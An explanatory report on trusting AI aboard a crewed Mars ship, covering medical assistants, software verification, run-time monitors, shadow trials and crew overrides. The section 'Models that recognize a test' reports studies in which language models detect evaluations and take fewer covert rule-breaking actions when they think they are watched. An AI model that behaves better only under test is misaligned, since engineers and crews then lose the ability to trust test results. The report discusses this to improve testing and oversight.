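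A crew member treating a patient with flank pain can't judge the assistant's medical reasoning, and its overall record may not help her much. Flank pain, the typical symptom of a kidney stone, was the case on which NASA's assistant scored lowest. But she can check for some of the most important signs of infection without the AI, by taking the patient's temperature and dipping a test strip in his urine. A stone that blocks an infected kidney can kill. Fluids and a painkiller would not be enough, and the patient may need surgeons to drain the kidney. Doctors could write a short list of such danger signs before launch. Checking them wouldn't prove that the diagnosis was right, but it could reveal one of the most dangerous errors in the plan.

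The ultrasound scan is a weaker check if the same AI tells her where to hold the probe and then interprets the picture, because a single flaw could affect both steps. She should send the images to Earth as well. Most stones take days or weeks to pass, so a flight surgeon's reply would usually arrive in time to change the treatment.

The assistant's estimate of each person's condition also matters. The patient may be in too much pain to describe his symptoms clearly, and the medical officer may have been awake for 20 hours. The assistant could then give her one short instruction at a time or suggest that a crewmate hold the probe. If the medical officer is the patient, the crew has lost the person best able to question the advice. The assistant could also misjudge a tired but competent officer as unfit and give her fewer choices just when her judgement is needed.

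A medical AI's estimate of its own reliability matters most when a scan is poor. If a kidney scan doesn't show the whole organ, the AI should tell the crew member, because "no stone found" would otherwise sound like good news. It should also lower its confidence if it was trained almost entirely on data from patients on Earth, since weightlessness shifts fluids and organs in the body.

*Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight* (Wojdecka, Balint and Platt, 2025) adds a fourth direction, the human's trust in herself. The geologist may have thought the pain was worst in the lower right abdomen, which could suggest appendicitis, and then dropped the idea because the assistant seemed so expert. Medical skills fade without practice, so some self-doubt would be reasonable after months in space. The paper suggests that the agent could run refresher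 training during the voyage. That could help her judge which of her own findings to rely on.

They also recommend showing the medical officer how likely each option is to be right and what would happen if it were wrong. This would be useful on a ship with a fixed supply of medicine, where the crew may have to decide whether to use its strongest antibiotic on a patient who probably doesn't need it.

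The framework helps designers find questions they might otherwise miss, but the evidence for it is limited. Experts developed scenarios by role-playing as astronauts and the agent, and they deliberately set clinical accuracy aside, sometimes calling the possible diagnoses "Condition A" and "Condition B". Nobody has yet shown that an interface built this way leads to better treatment or better-calibrated trust.

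### What clinicians' experience adds

There is far more evidence about doctors and nurses working with AI. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies and found that 121 reported positive results, such as better performance, faster work or greater acceptance. They warn against treating this as an estimate of how well such teams work, because the studies measured very different things, often in controlled settings.

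Very few studies measured whether clinicians relied on AI when they should have. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used people's own ratings, and only six measured how well calibrated that trust was. Twenty-eight reported that trust or willingness to use the AI rose. Only 11 reported that trust was in line with the AI's competence, and three of those also found signs that people sometimes relied on the AI too much.

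Training was one of the more promising remedies. Studies reported that people, especially novices, made better diagnoses and relied on a tool more appropriately after learning about that particular tool, its explanations and its uncertainty. The review also suggests, more tentatively, that less experienced clinicians gain the most from AI but are more likely to accept its mistakes.

The novices in these studies included resident doctors, who have finished medical school. If they have trouble recognizing wrong advice, a crew medical officer without a medical degree, such as a geologist with a few dozen hours of training, is likely to find it harder, and her automation bias could be worse. She could also benefit more from good advice, because she knows less medicine.

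The review found 88 studies on diagnosis but only 26 on treatment decisions, where NASA's assistant was weaker. Just four of those 26 judged success by patient outcomes. A study can show that doctors choose the recommended drug more often without showing that patients recover sooner.

Strong and colleagues also describe a mismatch between responsibility and control. Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible for the decision, even though the AI may have determined which possibilities the clinician considered. On a ship, making the medical officer formally responsible would do little to protect the patient if the officer had no practical way to disagree with the AI. A medical reference, a list of danger signs and a channel to a flight surgeon would give the officer at least some grounds to disagree.

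### Symptoms that a crew member hides

All of this assumes the patient tells someone about the problem. In one of Wojdecka and colleagues' scenarios, an astronaut due to walk on Mars becomes severely sleep-deprived on the way there but hides it because he worries about his medical privacy. The agent notices unusual sleep patterns, but its data sources disagree. When it raises the subject, he refuses to talk. He grows confused, and the agent alerts the medical officer and doctors on Earth.

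Astronauts and pilots have practical reasons to hide symptoms, since a diagnosis can keep them from flying. A kidney stone, for example, can ground a pilot. Unreported symptoms can make an accurate system much less useful. If an assistant recognizes 90% of illnesses from the symptoms people report, but people report only two-thirds of their illnesses, it will recognize 60% of the total. A wristband with sensors could detect some of the rest, but a crew member who fears the sensors may take it off.

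Wojdecka and colleagues propose separate systems for the individual and the crew. An astronaut could consult the agent privately, without being judged, and the agent could keep low-risk problems off the crew's shared display. It might also issue an "excuse note" that released someone from a task without giving the reason. The crew would agree before launch on which problems the agent must report and to whom.

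This seems better than either complete secrecy or complete openness. An astronaut might mention mild back pain early if he knew only the agent would hear it, and drinking extra water then might help prevent a larger kidney stone. But privacy has limits in a small cabin shared by four people, where the crew would soon notice an unexplained excuse note. The others also have a right to know if the person who will pilot the landing is becoming confused.

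The rules therefore need to be specific enough for an astronaut to know what the agent will report, such as "two nights with less than three hours' sleep before a spacewalk" rather than "serious risk to the mission". Unless the delay would be dangerous, the agent should tell the astronaut before it tells anyone else and give him a chance to report the problem first. If it broke an agreed rule even once, the whole crew might stop confiding in it for the rest of the voyage. Space agencies would also have to decide whether private consultations could affect an astronaut's next assignment, because a promise of secrecy aboard the ship gives little protection if managers can read the records afterwards.

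### Reducing supervision in stages

Utah offers an example of how doctors might hand over medical decisions gradually. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three levels of supervision:

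| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Review the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Check a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake. The patient numbers are reasonable for these treatments but would be low for anything dangerous. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 prescriptions without one, the upper limit would be 0.6%. Treating a set number of patients doesn't by itself show that the AI has done well, so reviewers would need to be ready to restore closer supervision if they found errors.

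NASA could use a similar approach, but a crew of four will never have 100 cases of kidney stones. Most of the record would have to come from patients on Earth. Simulations would cover rare emergencies, and a few real cases would come from the space station, where flight surgeons could approve each recommendation.

A more fundamental difference is that Utah's physicians can keep approving every prescription for as long as they need to, while supervision on the way to Mars loosens as the ship gets farther away, whether or not the assistant has proved reliable. The assistant would therefore need to pass through the stages before launch, separately for each kind of treatment. It might qualify to recommend fluids and a painkiller for a kidney stone but not to choose an antibiotic for an infected one. To choose the antibiotic, the medical officer would follow a procedure that flight surgeons had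 written in advance, and ask them to review her decision as soon as a message could get through.

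## What must engineers verify before a crew relies on an AI?

If an AI has to pass through stages of supervision before launch, somebody has to decide when it has passed, whether it assists with medical care, diagnoses a scrubber or closes a valve. Engineers split this work into verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need. Apollo 11's lander shows why they need both, because programmers wrote its throttle program to suit incorrect engine data.

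NASA has decades of practice verifying conventional software, where engineers can read the code, trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, and test the decisions in those lines. A trained model has no such lines to check, so engineers have to rely more on trials and on safeguards that limit the harm when the model is wrong.

### How NASA approves software for a crewed ship

NASA's Administrator must certify a spacecraft as human-rated before it first carries a crew. Human-rated means that the whole system, including its software, can carry people safely and give them a way to recover from emergencies. Technical Authorities, specialists funded separately from the program they oversee, review the evidence.

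The rules are spread across several documents, and NASA's *Human Rated Software Requirements* explains how they fit together. Software for a crewed ship must meet the Class A requirements of NPR 7150.2, the agency's software engineering rules, and 14 software-related clauses of NASA-STD-8719.29 (2023). NASA-STD-8739.8 covers software assurance, the independent checking of how developers work. NASA's *Applying Human Rating* identifies the relevant clauses of NASA-STD-3001, which covers crew health and the design of equipment for human use. NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024) adapts the whole set of rules to ships that leave Earth orbit.

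The current version of NPR 7150.2 is set to run until March 2027 (NASA, 2022), and NASA still named it among its software requirements in May 2026 (NASA, 2026). NASA's list of directives gives July 2025 as the end date for the certification procedure, NPR 8705.2C, though the agency often extends such dates.

Five clauses of the 2023 standard bear most directly on an onboard AI:

| Clause | What the spacecraft must do | Difficulty with a learned model |
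|---|---|---|
| 4.3.1 | Tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe | Identical copies of a model make identical mistakes |
| 4.3.5 | Limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously | Something has to recognize the bad output in time |
| 4.3.6 | Detect faults in critical systems and alert the crew | A model can be wrong without any sign of a fault |
| 4.3.9 | Perform the functions that keep the crew alive without help from Earth | Designers may have to give software more decisions |
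| 4.4.2 | Let the crew override automation where the switch to manual control is safe | The crew has to notice that something is wrong |

NASA's 1998 requirements called for critical systems to survive two failures wherever practical, and the 2003 and 2005 versions kept the number at two. Since 2008, the minimum has been one, and each program sets the exact level through its safety analysis.

Extra copies of a system only partly satisfy this clause. In its explanation of the standard, NASA warns that similar backups can all fail together under conditions nobody anticipated, and recommends considering a backup of a different design. Suppose a ship carries three computers running the same frozen model. If one chip fails, the other two computers outvote it, but if the model misreads an unfamiliar fault, all three make the same mistake and voting doesn't catch it. The one-page emergency chart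 from the HERA missions would be a better backup than a fourth computer, at least for the faults listed on it.

In clause 4.3.5, NASA also accepts that engineers can rarely prove a complex program free of dangerous behaviour, so the ship must be able to cope if the program misbehaves. This helps AI developers because the same approach could apply to a learned model, if engineers can build something around it that catches its dangerous outputs.

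### Why a learned model fits these rules badly

For safety-critical software, NASA requires 100% coverage by a method called modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a rule that starts the backup scrubber if two sensors both read high, or if someone presses a button. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Sensor 1 high | Sensor 2 high | Button pressed | Backup starts |
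|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | No | No |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests A and B differ only in sensor 1, A and C only in sensor 2, and C and D only in the button. The result changes within each pair, so each condition affects it. If a programmer had forgotten to connect the button, the software would fail test D.

A neural network has almost no decisions of this type. It mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the same few lines of code run whatever the input. A single ordinary test could execute nearly all of them and show almost nothing about how the network will respond to a different input. Rick Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology told a workshop for nuclear regulators that engineers cannot use this coverage method for neural networks. He also said that in aviation, verification takes up 88%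 of the effort on life-critical software and writing the code only 12%. Developers of a learned model can't get the coverage evidence that is the main product of that verification work.

With a language model, engineers also lose the link between a requirement and the code that meets it. A programmer can show a reviewer which part of a conventional program stops the cabin pressure from falling too low, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that distinguishes a stuck valve from a faulty sensor. Retraining the model to fix one mistake may also change its answers to other questions.

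NASA's handbook on software assurance lists related problems, including the model's dependence on its data and changes by outside suppliers. Pending a formal policy, it recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical work unless they have, among other things, a documented safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. There are few settled methods for building such a case. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that machine learning in safety-critical systems still needs new standards, regulations and ways of testing. ECSS's *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024), from the body that writes European space standards, offers guidelines for verifying learned functions but does not set requirements.

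### How many trials are enough?

Without the code to inspect, engineers can present the model with many faults and count its errors. Suppose it gets every one right. If its true reliability is R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence, engineers need so many trials that a model with exactly 99% reliability would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

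0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That makes 299 trials without a failure. The number grows roughly tenfold each time the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of ten, and a single failure raises it by more than half:

| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
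| 99.985% | about 20,000 | about 31,600 |

The second row is the minimum level that most respondents in Anderson's survey wanted. The last row is the success rate at which NASA's analysts found the risk from unforeseen failures on a Mars transit acceptable.

Developers need a model that is much more reliable than they hope to claim. A model that is 99% reliable has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, a model would need to be about 99.96% reliable.

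Real missions could never supply these numbers. NASA's estimate implies an average of 4.6 dangerous unforeseen failures per transit, so it would take 65 voyages to encounter 299. The problem is even more extreme in aviation. Hobbs and Li put the target for civil aircraft electronics at around one catastrophic fault in a billion, which regulators count per flight hour. Three billion hours of faultless testing would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Aircraft makers therefore combine tests with analysis of the design, but a black-box model allows much less of that analysis.

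### Representative of what?

Simulated trials are faster. At a minute each, one computer could run 20,000 in two weeks. But the calculation applies only if the faults in the trials resemble those the crew will meet and occur in about the same proportions.

Suppose a model passes 2,995 trials, all involving faults the engineers thought of, and so can claim 99.9%. On the voyage, one fault in ten is of a kind nobody thought of, and the model gets those right 70% of the time. Its reliability in flight would be:

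0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 96.9%

It would fail about once in 32 faults instead of once in 1,000. Nothing in the test results would give this away.

The trials must also differ in ways that could change whether the model gets them right. Engineers could generate 3,000 cases by taking 30 kinds of fault and varying the temperature and sensor noise a hundred times for each. If the model gets either all hundred versions of a fault right or all of them wrong, the cases amount to 30 trials, which support a claim of only about 90% reliability.

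Engineers don't have a full list of the faults that could occur on a first Mars voyage, so they can't draw a fair sample from it. Space station records help, but the station gets regular deliveries of spare parts, and its crews can send broken equipment home. A Mars ship would use pumps and seals of a different design and go years without resupply. Its crew would improvise repairs, so the ship would no longer match the simulator. The most dangerous faults may come from combinations of wear, dust and changes made by the crew that no ship has yet experienced.

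Old incidents make good test cases only if they weren't in the model's training data. A language model may have been trained on public accounts of the International Space Station's 2015 ammonia alarm, so a correct diagnosis could come from memory rather than reasoning. Engineers could use unpublished faults, or ask a separate team to invent some and keep them secret from the developers. Flying an uncrewed ship of the same design to Mars first would provide better data, though only from one voyage and without the wear that a crew causes.

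### Checking each decision

Engineers can sometimes check each of a model's decisions before anyone acts on it, so they don't need to know how reliable the model is. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars along routes planned by generative AI, covering 210 metres and then 246. Eurasia Review stresses that the AI ran on Earth. It proposed the waypoints, and engineers tested them on a digital twin, a detailed computer replica of the rover, before sending them to Mars.

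According to Anthropic, whose Claude models planned the routes, the engineers' review led to small changes, partly because the engineers had ground-level images of sand ripples that the AI had not seen. The drives are good evidence that an AI can draft a plan for people to verify, but they tell us little about how reliable it would be unsupervised, since there were only two drives and people corrected the plan first.

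A crew could use the same method for some repairs. Before replacing a valve, they could run the repair in a twin of the life-support system and check that carbon dioxide falls as intended. This would catch a plan that shuts off oxygen by mistake. It would be much less useful for catching a wrong diagnosis, because the twin would have to contain the real fault, which the crew doesn't know. The twin also has to match the ship, and Jack Lousma's simulators for STS-3 didn't match the shuttle.

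Engineers have to do more of their checks in advance when a decision can't wait. The rover could stay parked while they worked, but a leaking cabin would keep losing air.

### Freezing the model and grading the tests

Engineers need to freeze more than the model for their test results to apply in flight. A language model's answers can also depend on its standing instructions, the manuals it searches, the software that prepares the sensor readings, and settings that add randomness to its wording. Even a different type of computer chip can occasionally change an answer through tiny rounding differences. Engineers would have to test the whole package on the flight hardware, then give the ship a way to confirm that radiation had not changed any of the stored data.

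Freezing the AI's software ensures only that the crew has the version that passed its trials. If engineers send an update during the voyage, then strictly speaking the count of successful trials restarts at zero. In practice, they could rerun all the old trials on the new version overnight, but they would also need some new ones, because they may have tuned the update to pass the old ones.

Engineers can save effort by matching the amount of testing to the harm an error could do. Hobbs and Li describe a US military scale that ranks software from having no safety impact, through only influencing a decision, to controlling a hazard autonomously. On a Mars ship, a tool that finds spare parts might need 30 trials. A tool that advises on scrubber repairs might need 299 for each common fault, and a system that vents a module without crew approval would need thousands, plus independent safeguards.

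This scale is least reliable in the middle, for systems that only advise. It rates them as less dangerous because a person makes the decision, but if a crew accepts most of its AI's wrong recommendations, as the crew in the first section's example did, the AI is close to being in control. Engineers should therefore grade an advisory system on how people use it in rehearsals as well as on what it is wired to control.

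### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately break something and watch what the system does. They might freeze a sensor at its last reading, delay the data by a minute or cut the power mid-calculation. A NASA summary of past software failures in aerospace, reprinted by SciTechDaily, recommends more tests under abnormal conditions, with real hardware in the loop. It also recommends looking for wrong behaviour as well as crashes, and relying less on rebooting, which did rescue Apollo 11's computer, but partly by luck.

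Advanced Space, which operates the small lunar spacecraft CAPSTONE, uploaded a neural network to the spacecraft to design manoeuvres in flight. The first experiment accidentally triggered a software failure, which tested the error handling. In the second, the network designed a manoeuvre, and a separate onboard safety check validated it.

Fault injection can show that a system handles the faults testers chose, and it often reveals unexpected behavior, but it cannot cover every combination of faults. A life-support system with 100 parts that can each fail in one way has 100 single faults, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testers can and should simulate all the pairs, but real parts fail in more than one way, and the order and timing of failures also matter.

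### Monitors that don't need to understand the model

A run-time monitor is simple, separately checked software that watches a complex system and switches to a safe backup if the system is about to break a limit. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely way to certify learned controllers in the near future, because engineers can verify the monitor even if they can't verify the controller.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System contains no AI, but it is the best example of a monitor for a complex system that nobody can fully verify, in this case a pilot. It watches the flight path of an F-16 fighter, and if a crash is imminent it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014, and by 2023 it had received credit for saving 13 pilots. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so it acts only after a pilot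 would normally have reacted.

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of a controller and its monitor only if the two fail independently. Suppose 299 trials without a failure show that the controller gives a dangerous command less than 1% of the time, and 2,995 show that the monitor misses fewer than 0.1% of dangerous commands. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets past the monitor less than once in 100,000 times. Showing this by testing the two together would take about 300,000 trials. But if both rely on the same faulty pressure sensor, they can fail together, and the calculation is no longer valid.

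False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Curiosity rover's monitor, which checks the rover's state eight times a second during a drive and stops the rover if, for example, it tilts too far. At that rate, a monitor would make about 187 million checks during a nine-month transit. One false alarm per million checks would interrupt the crew's system nearly five times a week.

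A monitor also needs a safe state to switch the system to. A rover can stop, but Eurasia Review points out that a capsule falling through the atmosphere can't, so its safe response has to change with the phase of flight. A scrubber can stop for a while, but only as long as the crew can live without it.

The most serious gap in monitoring is bad advice. A monitor can check cabin pressure against a limit set by engineers, but it has no comparable limit for checking a diagnosis. If the AI blames a stuck valve when the sensor is at fault, the monitor detects nothing until the crew takes the valve apart and something else goes wrong. Monitors therefore suit an AI that controls equipment much better than one that advises the crew.

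### What mathematical proof can cover

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program obeys a rule for every possible input. Such proofs are feasible for the conventional code around a large language model, including the monitor, but far out of reach for the model's diagnoses, partly because nobody can write down exactly what a correct diagnosis is.

In an airlock, for example, the AI may request any sequence of commands, but a short conventional program opens the outer hatch only if the inner one is closed. Engineers can prove that no request will make that program open both at once. The crew would then not need to know how often the AI requests this, because the program would block the request.

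*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) proposes a design of this type for spacecraft guidance. A small language model translates plain-language commands into a formal planning language, which makes the plan's constraints explicit enough for software to screen. Learned components do the demanding work inside a verified run-time shield. The "asymmetry" is that the design requires high reliability from the shield and high capability from the rest of the system.

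A proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Even a flawless airlock program can open the outer hatch if the inner hatch's sensor reads "closed" while a glove is stuck in the seal. A proof also cannot show that the designers chose the right rule, since the crew might need both hatches open in some emergencies.

### Letting the AI decide without acting

In shadow operation, an AI receives live data and records what it would do, while people or older software stay in charge. Engineers then compare its decisions with what happened. Mission controllers introduced AEGIS, software that picks rocks for a Mars rover to study, in a similar way. They let it carry out more and more of the planning steps before allowing it to make an observation, as Hobbs and colleagues describe.

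AstroForge, a company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans to run its Solo software in shadow mode on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2. It then intends to put Solo in control of Autonomy-1 in 2027, with no commands from the ground after the spacecraft separates from its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). Testing Solo in shadow mode before giving it control is sensible, although one flight will yield only a small sample. An uncrewed asteroid probe is a good place to find out whether that flight was enough.

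According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026), a neural network controlled a small satellite's orientation in orbit without human help, after extensive simulation and laboratory tests. The laboratory's new safety software ran in shadow mode, so it only recorded how it would have responded. One part of the software detects when the network is nearing situations that nobody has verified, and another steps in near preset limits. Shadow mode was a reasonable way to measure the monitor's false alarms on a satellite with nobody aboard, but with a crew, engineers would have to test the monitor before letting the network steer.

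The space station would be the natural place for a shadow trial of a Mars ship's AI. The AI could diagnose each real anomaly and record its final answer before controllers found the cause. Unlike simulated faults, these anomalies would come with the noise and missing data of a working spacecraft, but they would come slowly. If the station had five suitable anomalies a month, a year without an error would support a claim of 95% reliability, and that claim would apply mostly to minor faults.

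Shadow operation also doesn't show what would happen if the AI's decisions were carried out. If the AI would have closed a valve that the controllers left open, nobody learns what closing it would have done. When a system makes a series of decisions, its earlier choices may also gradually create problems, which can't happen while somebody else is in control.

### The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels

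NASA has long rated technologies from 1, a basic idea, to 9, proven in flight. Hobbs and colleagues, from NASA, the US Air Force and other organizations, proposed a version for autonomous systems with two scales. The first measures the system's maturity, including its implementation, setting, operator interface and test evidence. The second is based on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable.

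| Level | Evidence that the system works | Who accepts and understands it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designers have considered some risks, with no code yet | The designer accepts the concept |
| 2 | Simple simulations, with safety concerns identified | The designer can follow what it does |
| 3 | Basic operation in rough simulations | A tester |
| 4 | A small but informative set of scenarios | A tester, including where errors are likely |
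| 5 | Real-time tests with highly realistic inputs | An operator, in simulation |
| 6 | Qualification tests, normal and abnormal, on relevant hardware | An operator, in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Trials in space or something close to it, perhaps with a run-time monitor | An operator, in real operations |
| 8 | All formal tests passed, including stress tests | An operator, including where errors are known to occur |
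| 9 | Successful missions in several programs | The whole community of operators |

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary neural network that docks satellites. At level 7 a real satellite in orbit practises its approach to a target that exists only in a computer on the ground, so a mistake can't cause a collision. They also describe tests in which two real spacecraft stay 50 km apart while their software behaves as if they were 1 km apart. Engineers could do something similar on a crewed ship by feeding simulated faults to an AI that isn't connected to the real valves.

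Using two scales shows when acceptance of a system doesn't match the evidence for it. People trust a system too much if it is at level 4 for evidence and level 8 for acceptance, while the opposite combination suggests that they are refusing something useful. But the second scale measures acceptance, not calibrated trust, so persuasive explanations alone might raise a system by a level or two.

The scales also need more work, as their creators acknowledge for the trust scale. The software description at level 7 repeats the one at level 3, including its mention of early prototypes. This looks like an editing mistake. The first crew to Mars will not have a level 9 system for Mars, because level 9 requires success in several programs. At most, it could have a level 9 system for the space station.

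### Models that recognize a test

All of this testing depends on the model behaving the same way in a test as in use. That is a safe assumption for a conventional program, or a small network that reads sensor values, if the inputs match, but it is less safe for large language models.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. Their models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Anthropic reported that year that suppressing internal signals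 of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it misbehave somewhat more often in some tests. By early 2026, the International AI Safety Report was warning that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

These experiments mostly concerned misconduct, and nobody has shown that a model diagnoses a pump less carefully when it believes the pump is real. But if a model double-checks its work only when it recognizes a test, engineers who see 299 clean trials will overestimate how careful it will be on the mission.

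An assistant that has seen thousands of staged leaks might make the opposite mistake and take a real leak for another exercise, which could be worse on a ship. Engineers could instruct it to treat every alarm as real, but they would still need to check whether it does.

Engineers could start by giving the model pairs of cases that contain the same fault, one presented as an obvious exercise and the other built from real station data, and comparing the answers. Shadow operation is an even better check because the data are live. Engineers with access to the model's internals could also suppress the signals of test awareness, as Anthropic did, and see whether its diagnoses change. If they do, the ordinary test results deserve less weight. A monitor or a proven interlock has an advantage because it works the same way whether or not the model detects a test.

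### What a review board needs, and what a crew needs

Before launch, a review board needs evidence about the system as a whole to decide whether it is safe enough to fly, such as the number of trials, the failure rate, the hazards the designers found and the safeguards against each. During the mission, crew members need to know whether to believe each piece of advice the AI gives.

A review board's overall reliability figure may not help a crew member much when she faces a particular fault. If a model passes 3,000 trials spread evenly over 30 kinds of fault, the board can accept a claim of 99.9% reliability overall. But each kind had only 100 trials, which support a claim of 97% for that kind. The trials support no claim about untested kinds of fault.

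An AI's errors in testing are often more useful to a crew member than its successes. Suppose engineers test a model on 400 stuck valves and 300 faulty sensors, and it confuses the two in nine cases, all of them with cabin humidity above 70%. The board sees that the model was right 98.7% of the time, but the crew member needs to know when it was wrong. She can then hold the portable monitor next to the sensor before touching the valve whenever the air is damp. She also needs to know that the engineers never tested the model on both faults at once.

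## When should the crew be able to overrule the system, and when should it act first?

A crew member can use test results to judge which of the AI's answers to doubt, but when the AI controls equipment, she also needs to be able to stop it. An override works only if she has time to notice the problem and use it. The crew should therefore be able to overrule nearly everything the AI does, but the AI should act first in the few emergencies that would kill people before they understood what was happening.

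### The case for a permanent override

A commander who is accountable for what happens aboard needs to be able to stop the software from acting. If it vents a module and she can't stop it, blaming her is unfair and makes nobody safer.

Engineers also can't write rules for situations they haven't imagined. Neil Armstrong flew past boulders that his computer could not detect. Soyuz crews have twice switched off a faulty automatic docking system and docked by hand (Moore, Dilda and colleagues, 2019, *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency*).

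The crew also bears the risk. If the AI is wrong about a leak, its programmers will still be safe on Earth. This gives the astronauts a strong claim to the final say, but the claim belongs to all of them, because one person who overrides the system in a panic risks three other lives on her own judgement.

NASA (2023) defines manual control as the crew's ability to bypass automation and control a system directly. NASA requires crew control wherever the mission depends on it or where it would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. But it requires an override of automation only where switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe, whereas nearly everyone in Anderson's survey wanted an override at all times.

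NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the Starship lunar lander will meet the manual control requirement. NASA's inspector general warned that automation could become the only way to land if they don't resolve this before a major design review (quoted in SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, 2026). The auditors called manual control "part of an essential crew survival strategy" (quoted in Tribou, *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*).

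NASA waived the requirement for Crew Dragon, though presumably not for flight near the station, where Doug Hurley flew the capsule by hand. But SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Crew Dragon for years, and Starship will have no comparable record before it lands a crew. jatan.space's *Moon Monday Issue 276* reports that Chinese astronauts already train in a simulator of their Lanyue lander with controls for overriding an automatic touchdown. An override needs displays, controls and training, which designers have to plan years before anyone knows whether the crew will need them.

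### Why an override is not enough

An override protects a crew only if somebody is awake, notices the problem, judges it correctly and reaches the controls in time. Some faults make this harder by raising carbon dioxide or lowering air pressure, both of which impair thinking. A crew may therefore be least able to judge its life-support software when the air is bad.

A wrong override can also be fatal. If the software stops the ventilation because of a real ammonia leak, a crew member who thinks the alarm is false could restart the fans and spread the gas.

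Suppose software takes the wrong action in 1% of emergencies, and the crew overrules 80% of its wrong actions but also 2% of its right ones. The ship would take the wrong action in about 2.2% of emergencies, more than twice as often as if the crew had never intervened. If the software were wrong in 10% of emergencies, the same crew would reduce the error rate to 3.8%. A crew therefore has to be more careful about overruling the software as it improves.

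### Comparing three times

For any particular fault, designers can settle much of this dispute by comparing three times:

- **Time to harm (H)** runs from the alarm until the fault does serious damage.
- **Time to understand (U)** is how long a person needs to work out the fault well enough to choose a response.
- **Time to take effect (T)** is how long that response needs to work.

People can safely decide first if:

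U + T < H

If the crew would take too long, the system has to act first. If T alone is longer than H, neither the crew nor the system can help, and engineers need to prevent the fault or find a faster response. Developers should already have estimates of H, because NASA expects "time-to-effect" analyses as part of the safety evidence for software. For U, they should use the time a tired crew would need after waking to an alarm, since an average from daytime drills would be too optimistic.

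The table applies the comparison to four emergencies. The leak times come from a standard formula for air escaping into a vacuum, and the other figures are assumptions for illustration.

| Emergency | Time to harm | Time to understand | Time to take effect | Who should act first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise in carbon dioxide | 7 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | Crew |
| Hull puncture 1 cm wide | 74 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute | Crew |
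| Hull puncture 3 cm wide | 8 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute | System |
| Rocket failing during launch | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | System |

In the carbon dioxide case, a crew that needs three hours for the repair has four hours to find the cause. That is enough time to check the sensor and exchange several messages with Earth, so the AI should advise and wait. It could still start a backup scrubber at once, because this has little downside and the crew can easily reverse it. If nobody has responded after four hours, a three-hour repair would finish too late, and the AI should take whatever emergency steps the crew has authorized.

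The hull puncture shows why designers can't assign authority by the name of the fault. For a cabin of 100 cubic metres, the time until the pressure halves is roughly:

cabin volume × ln 2 / (area of hole × 199 m/s)

Half of normal pressure is about the air pressure at an altitude of 5,500 metres. A hole three times as wide has nine times the area, so the air escapes nine times as fast. The crew could find a 1 cm hole and seal off the module in time, but with a 3 cm hole the pressure would halve before they found it.

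The crew of Mir needed about 11 minutes to close a hatch with cables running through it. With the larger hole in this example, that would have been too slow even if they had made the right decision instantly. Keeping the hatchway clear would help more than improving the AI.

An automatic hatch could also trap somebody. If the leaking module held 25 of the cabin's 100 cubic metres, sealing it would leave anyone inside with about two minutes before the pressure halved. After 20 seconds, the pressure difference would push on a half-square-metre hatch with a force equal to the weight of about half a tonne. If the hatch opened against that force, nobody could pull it open by hand, and an override button would be useless unless it also let air through to equalize the pressure. The system should therefore close a hatch automatically only when it can confirm that the module is empty.

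In a launch abort, an escape system pulls the crew away from a failing rocket. NASA gives automated abort initiation as an example of what a crew should be able to override, but nobody could review the decision in two seconds. In practice, the crew can only trigger an abort that the software has missed, or disable the automatic trigger beforehand if its sensors are faulty.

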